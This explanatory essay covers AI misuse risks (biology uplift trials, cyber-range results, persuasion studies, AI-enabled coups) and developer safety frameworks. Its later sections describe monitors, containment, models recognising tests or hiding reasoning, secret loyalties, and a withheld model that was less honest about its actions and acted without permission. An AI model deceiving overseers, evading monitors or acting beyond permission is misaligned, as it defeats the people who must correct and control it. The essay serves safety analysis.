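Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they had before. Suppose 10,000 beginners want to carry out an attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. On average, one of them succeeds each year. Ten experts also want to carry it out, and each has a 1% chance. Now suppose AI multiplies each beginner's chance by 1.4 and each expert's by 5.

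| | Beginners | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.01% | 1% |
| Attacks per year without AI | 1 | 0.1 |
| Uplift | 1.4 times | 5 times |
| Attacks per year with AI | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Added attacks per year | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The small uplift for many people adds as many attacks as the large uplift for a few. A developer that tested only how much its model helps experts would miss half the increase.

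The comparison changes if the attacks differ in severity. If each expert attack did ten times as much damage, the experts would add ten times as much harm. The number of people who try could also grow, since some who wouldn't try with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success might do so once the odds improved.

A ratio also can't measure a higher ceiling. If nobody can currently make a weapon, everyone's starting chance is zero, and multiplying zero by 5 still gives zero. Nobody could safely run a trial in which experts tried to build one, either. The best experimental evidence is therefore about wider access.

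### A trial of beginners in biology

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models, while the other half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

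The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, a difference of one person is weak evidence of any effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial therefore can't rule out an uplift as large as the one for beginners in the example.

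In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility that AI lowers the chance of success, but the researchers put the probability that it helps at 85.5%. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group, so AI may have helped people get started more than it helped them finish.

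These gains are smaller than the models' scores on biology exams would suggest. In AISI's tests, leading models have far surpassed PhD-level experts at answering questions, but AISI adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a trained researcher can give. In the trial, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the weeks, participants with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

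The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, so it tested only models from the middle of that year. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 only a few days before. The results came out in February 2026, and by the end of that year the leading models were several generations newer. This delay is hard to avoid, because growing cells takes weeks whichever model people use, and companies now release new models every few months.

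Later models could provide more uplift, particularly if they make fewer errors with DNA sequences or if people connect them to automated laboratory equipment. But the trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and the models' safety filters were off. They did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide what they were doing.

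The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) stated more definitely that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The trial's results for growing cells lend this some support, but its results for the whole sequence do not.

In 2026, Anthropic was already concerned about help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but did not think its models had crossed its capability threshold for novel ones. The trial does not contradict this position, because it tested only beginners using older models, and an uplift of 1.4 would be a reason for concern if enough people tried. The trial has no bearing on novel weapons, because experts could already do every task in it.

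### Cyberattacks

AI can carry out attacks on computer networks as well as advise on them, because these attacks need no laboratory. AISI tests this ability by instructing models to attack simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps per attempt on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

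AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt.

| Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
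| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429 of computing for each success on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168, so both time and cost fell by more than 60%. These figures leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short.

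Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats from AISI. The models ran without their safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. Some security features were off, and the software lacked recent updates. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with larger budgets or a person guiding them. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

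The lack of defenders may be the most important of these caveats. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on individual network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on challenges that required it to avoid detection, compared with 51% for Sol. GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved more at breaking in than at staying hidden, and a range without defenders tests only the first skill. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI called its own range hardened too, but the two organisations may define the word differently.

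AISI also measures models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, but uses the task length they can complete 80% of the time, not half. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. These estimates are uncertain, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models complete nearly all of them. AISI also limited how much text the models could process for each task, which kept the results comparable over time but made the models look weaker than they are.

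Criminals and governments already use AI in real attacks. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, but only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or mistook public information for secrets. The case suggests that AI can also let the same experts attack more targets with less labour. The group presumably had skilled hackers already, so this is not a very good example of AI making attacks possible for unskilled people, or of AI giving experts abilities they lacked.

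Later attacks are better evidence of wider access. In November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects AI models to hacking tools. Its developer said it was meant only for authorised security tests, but attackers had been using it since at least August. The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Some attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

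Reports differ on how successful one of the other campaigns was. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says that attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service. International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* says the number counts sign-in attempts, not confirmed breaches. It is also unclear how much the AI helped, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved with older hacking tools.

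### Persuasion

Fraud and propaganda depend on persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 online conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

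| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Many of them later spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

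AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can provide. The AI replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart, so a propagandist would lose little persuasiveness by lying.

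The researchers also tested whether AI could change people's behaviour. After talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Donations test this more closely than changes of opinion do, because donating cost participants money. But giving a few pence to charity is very different from sending your savings to a fraudster.

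The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate four and a half months later. A propagandist would therefore probably have to keep talking to people, and most people won't spend 14 minutes in a text conversation with a stranger unless someone pays them.

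More capable models may not be much more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites large experiments in which the factual richness of an answer mattered more than the model's size. If so, the danger from persuasion may grow mainly because AI can hold millions of conversations cheaply, not because each new model is much more persuasive in any one conversation.

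### What limits the harm

Physical work limits biological attacks much more than cyberattacks. A biological attacker has to obtain materials, keep cells alive and test whether the product works, and advice can speed up only some of this.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and a security flaw is useful to whichever side finds it first. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used leading models to look for security mistakes in its own systems. According to Fortune (2026), Astra found two previously unknown software flaws during OpenAI's tests and used them in an attack, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

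Developers can also restrict who may use a model. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group of organisations and reserved its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a smaller group. Restricted access gives defenders a head start only until attackers have a comparable model.

Finally, models can refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would still have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several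 hours between model generations. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

### What weakens the limits

Refusals, monitoring and restricted access all depend on the developer controlling the model. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

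Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. On short cybersecurity tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. These figures cover only cybersecurity, and the gap may differ in other fields.

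If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. AISI has said that open-weight models may reach comparable cybersecurity skill in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. But AISI also warned that the gap it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

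Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At listed prices, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker with thousands of targets may prefer a cheap model that sometimes works to an expensive one that works more often. According to the FBI alert on the ARTEX attacks, for example, attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models because the models were capable and cheap and showed no obvious safeguards when users presented the work as security testing.

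Attackers can get around controls on closed models too. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found some ARTEX users stealing the keys that give customers access to commercial AI models, and using them to pay for the search for more keys. Taking a dangerous tool offline does not necessarily stop its spread either. ARTEX's developer took down the original in October, but copies and a commercial version continued to circulate.

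An open-weight model could give detailed advice on carrying out a biological attack without refusing, but its user would still have to do the laboratory work.

### Seizing power with AI

Restricting access to AI does not prevent misuse by the people who control that access. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group could seize power using AI systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. Forethought, the research group that published the report, writes in its summary, *AI-enabled coups*, that the people most likely to attempt this are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

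Today, someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and technicians to keep communications working. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their jobs would make their refusal matter less.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. A leader might replace people with AI systems openly loyal only to that leader. Someone might give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve everyone but really serve one person. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until nobody could stop them. A secret loyalty could be as hard to find as misalignment, because a system that detected it was being tested could hide either.

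Competition makes a coup by one company less likely. Several companies are close to the frontier and open-weight models are only months behind, so some argue that no group will have such a system to itself. But a short lead could become more valuable if AI accelerated research. If research moved ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. A company or government could also keep its best system secret.

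Another objection draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. An AI system, however clever, can't occupy a capital city unless someone gives it weapons or control over people who have them. This is a good reason to doubt that a company's chief executive could take over a country with software alone. The objection is less reassuring about presidents and generals, who already control weapons and could give AI access to them.

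AI systems might also refuse to take part in a coup. Developers could train them to refuse illegal orders from anyone, and a large AI workforce that did so would be a strong protection. But this protection depends on the developers, who might be planning the coup themselves or be under pressure from a government that is.

The plotters could also lose control of their own AI. They would have to trust it with weapons and security, and might have few people left who could stop it. This should discourage careful plotters, but if reckless ones went ahead, a misaligned system could end up with the power instead. Misuse would then increase the risk from misalignment, because the plotters would give the system access it might never have gained on its own.

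To prevent such coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies check their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their most advanced systems with several other parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Each additional user of a shared system is another possible source of misuse or theft, but a company could share its best system without publishing the weights, for example by giving access only to a legislature, a court and an independent auditor.

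The argument is about systems that may not exist yet, and nobody has seen a coup attempted this way, so its strength depends on how plausible the steps are. But influence could become concentrated well before a coup was possible. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if campaigns come to rely on AI for persuasion, the companies that own the best models could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

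### Whether superintelligence would favour attack or defence

If both attackers and defenders had superintelligent systems, the outcome would depend on what each side had to do and how quickly it could do it.

In cybersecurity, defenders may win in the long run. A software company has its own source code and can search it for flaws before release. For the most important programs, it could have a computer prove that certain kinds of flaw are absent. If the company removed flaws faster than new code added them, attackers would find fewer and fewer.

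The years before that could be much worse. A fix protects only the computers it is installed on, and many organisations rely on old equipment that nobody updates. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if they can't update or monitor them. Few organisations work that fast. Attackers also need only one way in, and some staff will still give their passwords to a convincing caller.

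Biological attacks look harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A software company can send a fix to a billion computers overnight. Even if a superintelligence designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to everyone while the disease spread. An attacker also has to do slow physical work, but has to succeed only once, because a pathogen makes its own copies. Better ventilation, stocks of masks and checks on who orders DNA would help against many pathogens, but only if they were in place before an attack.

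The risk from AI persuasion is harder to predict. If true and false claims are equally convincing, a liar has the advantage, because inventing a claim takes less work than checking one. But the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments heard only one side. In a real election, the other side would have AI too, and voters could ask an AI they trusted to check what they had heard. Such checks would help only if people used them and the AI systems were honest.

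Getting the best AI first would help defenders most where they could act on its advice quickly. A four-month lead might be enough to search an important program for flaws and fix most of the ones found, but it would be far too short to build vaccine factories or replace the ventilation in a country's schools.

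## What developers say they do to prevent misuse and misalignment

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published account of how an AI developer plans to prevent misuse and misalignment. It considers only incidents severe enough to significantly harm humanity. Companies can correct most faults after users report them, but they have to prepare safeguards against these incidents before there is clear evidence that AI is capable of causing them.

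The plan covers AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This bar for AGI is well below superintelligence but much higher than the median human, the bar other researchers at the same company chose a year later. Shah and colleagues leave any new risks from superintelligence to future research.

### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues divide the causes of severe harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They use "misuse" in the usual sense, but limit misalignment to cases where the AI system knowingly does harm that its developer did not want, for example by giving reviewers a convincing answer that it knows is wrong. Mistakes happen when the system doesn't know its action will do harm. For example, an AI running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. Structural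 risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The word "knowingly" excludes some behaviour that a broader definition of misalignment would include, such as the accident on the power grid. But Shah and colleagues interpret it very loosely. Their definition includes a system that picked up an instinctive bias in training, and even one that sincerely believes its developer is wrong about what is harmful.

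Developers concentrate on misuse and misalignment because each involves an adversary, either the user or the AI, that may try to get around a safeguard. They expect ordinary engineering practices such as testing to prevent most mistakes, because mistakes involve no adversary. They can also release systems in stages and keep AI out of extremely high-stakes situations. Structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which no company can create alone.

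This is a sensible way to limit a technical plan, but the four areas overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. Competition could also lead companies to weaken their safeguards against misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They call technical work only half of the picture and say common standards are needed to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety".

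### What the plan assumes

The plan rests on four assumptions about how AI will develop, and some matter more than others.

Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to current methods producing AI beyond human level. People alone could not supervise systems far more capable than themselves, so the group's plan relies on amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI. If AI did stop at human level, people would need less of this help, but the safeguards would still work.

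They are very uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but they find 2030 plausible. They therefore prefer safeguards that developers can quickly add to current training methods over ones with stronger theoretical guarantees that might not be ready in time. If powerful AI takes decades, they will have passed over better options. If it arrives by a different route, as LeCun expects, some safeguards built for today's models may not work on it.

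They also find it plausible that AI research done by AI will set off runaway acceleration. Safeguards that depend on people noticing a problem and reacting would be the first to fail, because several new systems might appear before anyone had finished investigating the previous one. They say AI may have to do more of the safety work, but people would then have to decide whether they can trust that work. If research does not accelerate, people have more time and the safeguards are easier to apply.

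The plan depends most on continuity, the assumption that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not cause large, sudden jumps in general ability. Under this assumption, AI could still make a decade of progress in one year, but it would pass through every stage on the way. If one training run instead produced a system far beyond its predecessor, developers could learn little about it from tests on the predecessor, and safeguards prepared for the next few stages could all be too weak. Shah and colleagues concede that a single step from today's chatbots to AI that makes all human work obsolete would very likely bring some major problem they had not foreseen.

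AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range, but this error does not refute this assumption. The range tests one skill, and outsiders don't know how much extra computing power and research went into the models that solved it. Still, progress can be continuous and surprise people, and safeguards prepared in advance are useful only if the developer knows roughly when it will need them.

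### GPT-6 Astra, from test to release

Developers mostly handle misuse with what Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company delays it until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a beginner through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must make sure consumers can't easily get that help from it. People can agree on what a company should do with such a model even if they disagree about whether one is coming soon.

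OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this approach to three capabilities, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger, while one at the Critical level could create a new kind. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Capability | High | Critical |
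|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
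| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

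GPT-6 Astra went through this process in 2026. A developer first tests for the dangerous capability, using a version of the model that rarely refuses. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included information about them, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

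The developer then compares the results with its thresholds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI then limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access next through Daybreak Blue, a programme that supports defenders. Other users got a version trained to refuse more cybersecurity requests. OpenAI also monitored more of the activity on risky accounts, since a user can spread a harmful request over several conversations. It warned that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.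 Interrupting defenders reduces safety as well as convenience, because they are supposed to benefit from having the model first.

None of these restrictions would stop someone who had stolen the model's weights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI encrypted the weights, strengthened other protections for them and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model.

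Developers still have to check whether the safeguards work. Shah and colleagues recommend a "red team" that attacks them as a criminal would. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may try much harder. It should also be separate from the people who built the safeguards, who may miss flaws in their own work. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model would be better than guarding it, but nobody has found a reliable way to do this without damaging useful abilities.

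Astra's release shows that a company can follow such a sequence under commercial pressure, and that it may get little warning. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough 25 days after its first announcement. People had been working with Astra before the announcement, under security that OpenAI then decided was inadequate.

### Two lines of defence against misalignment

Shah and colleagues' first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model to do what its developers want. Developers use amplified oversight to judge the model's behaviour, then use those judgements to train it. They also look for unusual situations where the model might behave differently and train it on those too.

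The second line of defence is there in case the training has failed. The developer treats the AI like an employee who might be disloyal, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. Developers may want to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training, because a model rewarded for not setting off the monitor might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

A second line of defence reduces risk, but by less if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. If training prevented 90% of harmful actions and monitoring caught 90% of the rest, only 1% would get through. But a model that has learned to fool the people who train it may be able to fool its monitors too. If monitoring caught only half of what training missed, 5% would get through.

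OpenAI similarly combines alignment with monitoring and security. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the balance changes as a model moves from research to use by employees and then by the public. During training, when nobody yet knows how well aligned the model is, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring it. It trains its leading models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models try to break out so that people can fix the weaknesses these teams find. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains access to more of the world. The model has to pass a safety review before employees can use it and another before the public can.

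OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can quickly show that it was a false alarm.

The Hugging Face incident exposed a weakness in how OpenAI had applied these defences. OpenAI says later tests suggest that the safeguards already in its public products would have prevented the attack. But the company had switched off some protections for the evaluation, and its internal monitoring did not cover every training run and test that used tools. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. Developers have an incentive to leave such gaps when complete coverage slows research and uses a fifth more computing power.

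OpenAI says that its safeguards cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable, and it wants future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger them. It also expects AI to soon do most of its security work, including defence against other AI. If so, those safeguards will depend partly on how far OpenAI can trust the AI systems doing that work.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. The main difference from ordinary testing is that a company has to show why finding nothing alarming in its tests is good evidence that the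 model is safe, instead of simply releasing the model.

Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot cause the harm. If the model can, the developer has to show that its safeguards have withstood determined attacks. OpenAI could not make an inability case for Astra in cybersecurity, so it had to depend on its safeguards.

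A company might argue that a training run can't harm anyone outside the company because the model can't reach the internet, monitors would catch an attempt, and the model is unlikely to try. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as failed attempts to break out. A reviewer can then ask what would make the claims false and whether one hidden fault could undermine them all.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning. They do not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should remove faulty tasks that reward cheating, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop a training run if this happens too often. Developers should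 also keep records that nobody can alter. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, because a model rewarded for good-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. But it had begun using them by 18 November. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was not sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought following them in full would be a huge improvement on current practice.

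Safety cases can still give false confidence. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a safety case based on that behaviour may look rigorous but be wrong. A company may also be too easily persuaded by an argument for releasing its own product, so it matters whether someone outside the company can reject that argument.

### The three companies' frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses tests that give early warning of dangerous capabilities. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares the companies' 2025 policies, reports that Google DeepMind's internal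 safety and responsibility councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

Anthropic's 2025 policy sent high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. It also included a requirement much like a safety case, under which Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Version 3.0, a February 2026 rewrite of the policy, relies heavily on published risk reports and drops an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

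*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier comparison by METR, found that all three companies had conditions for halting development if their safeguards were not good enough. Anthropic's change shows how easily a company can remove such a condition from a policy it wrote itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act make some of these practices binding on developers of the most capable models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, which the company is free to change. The processes it describes for meeting the law apply mainly to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. But most of the agents that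 attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The companies also set different thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year, and METR thinks the company may already have crossed it. OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher, at five times the pace of 2024. At that pace, three months would bring 15 months of progress, so OpenAI could be well into an acceleration before it could prove that the speed-up was lasting. A superhuman research scientist would also meet the Critical threshold, and this criterion is supposed to give earlier warning.

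The only specific requirement at OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is stronger security, while at the Critical level OpenAI must halt development until it has defined adequate safeguards. A company whose research had sped up fourfold could therefore continue with better security alone. Shah and colleagues treat a runaway loop as a serious possibility, but their plan covers only some aspects of recursive improvement.

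### Companies that judge themselves

A company that sets its own thresholds also decides whether it has crossed them and whether its safeguards are good enough. Kasirzadeh (2024) studied an early version of Anthropic's policy in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* and found too little justification for its numerical thresholds. She also asked who would hold a company to account if it wrongly decided that a model was below a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, criticizes OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could mean a 1 in 100 chance of failure or a 1 in 10,000 chance.

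The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when Astra may have reached it, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but continued some under stricter controls. It may have been right that those controls were sufficient, but it was still writing the standard they had to meet.

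One reply is that companies do sometimes withhold a model because of their own tests. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to act without permission. This is good evidence that the company's tests can affect its decisions, but weaker evidence of what it would do if safety and profit conflicted, because customers don't want a dishonest assistant either. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

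Developers also say they want outside rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027. But a standards body run by the largest developers would still leave them judging themselves unless outsiders could overrule them. Voluntary if-then commitments can also help lawmakers write outside rules, by letting them see which rules work before making them compulsory.

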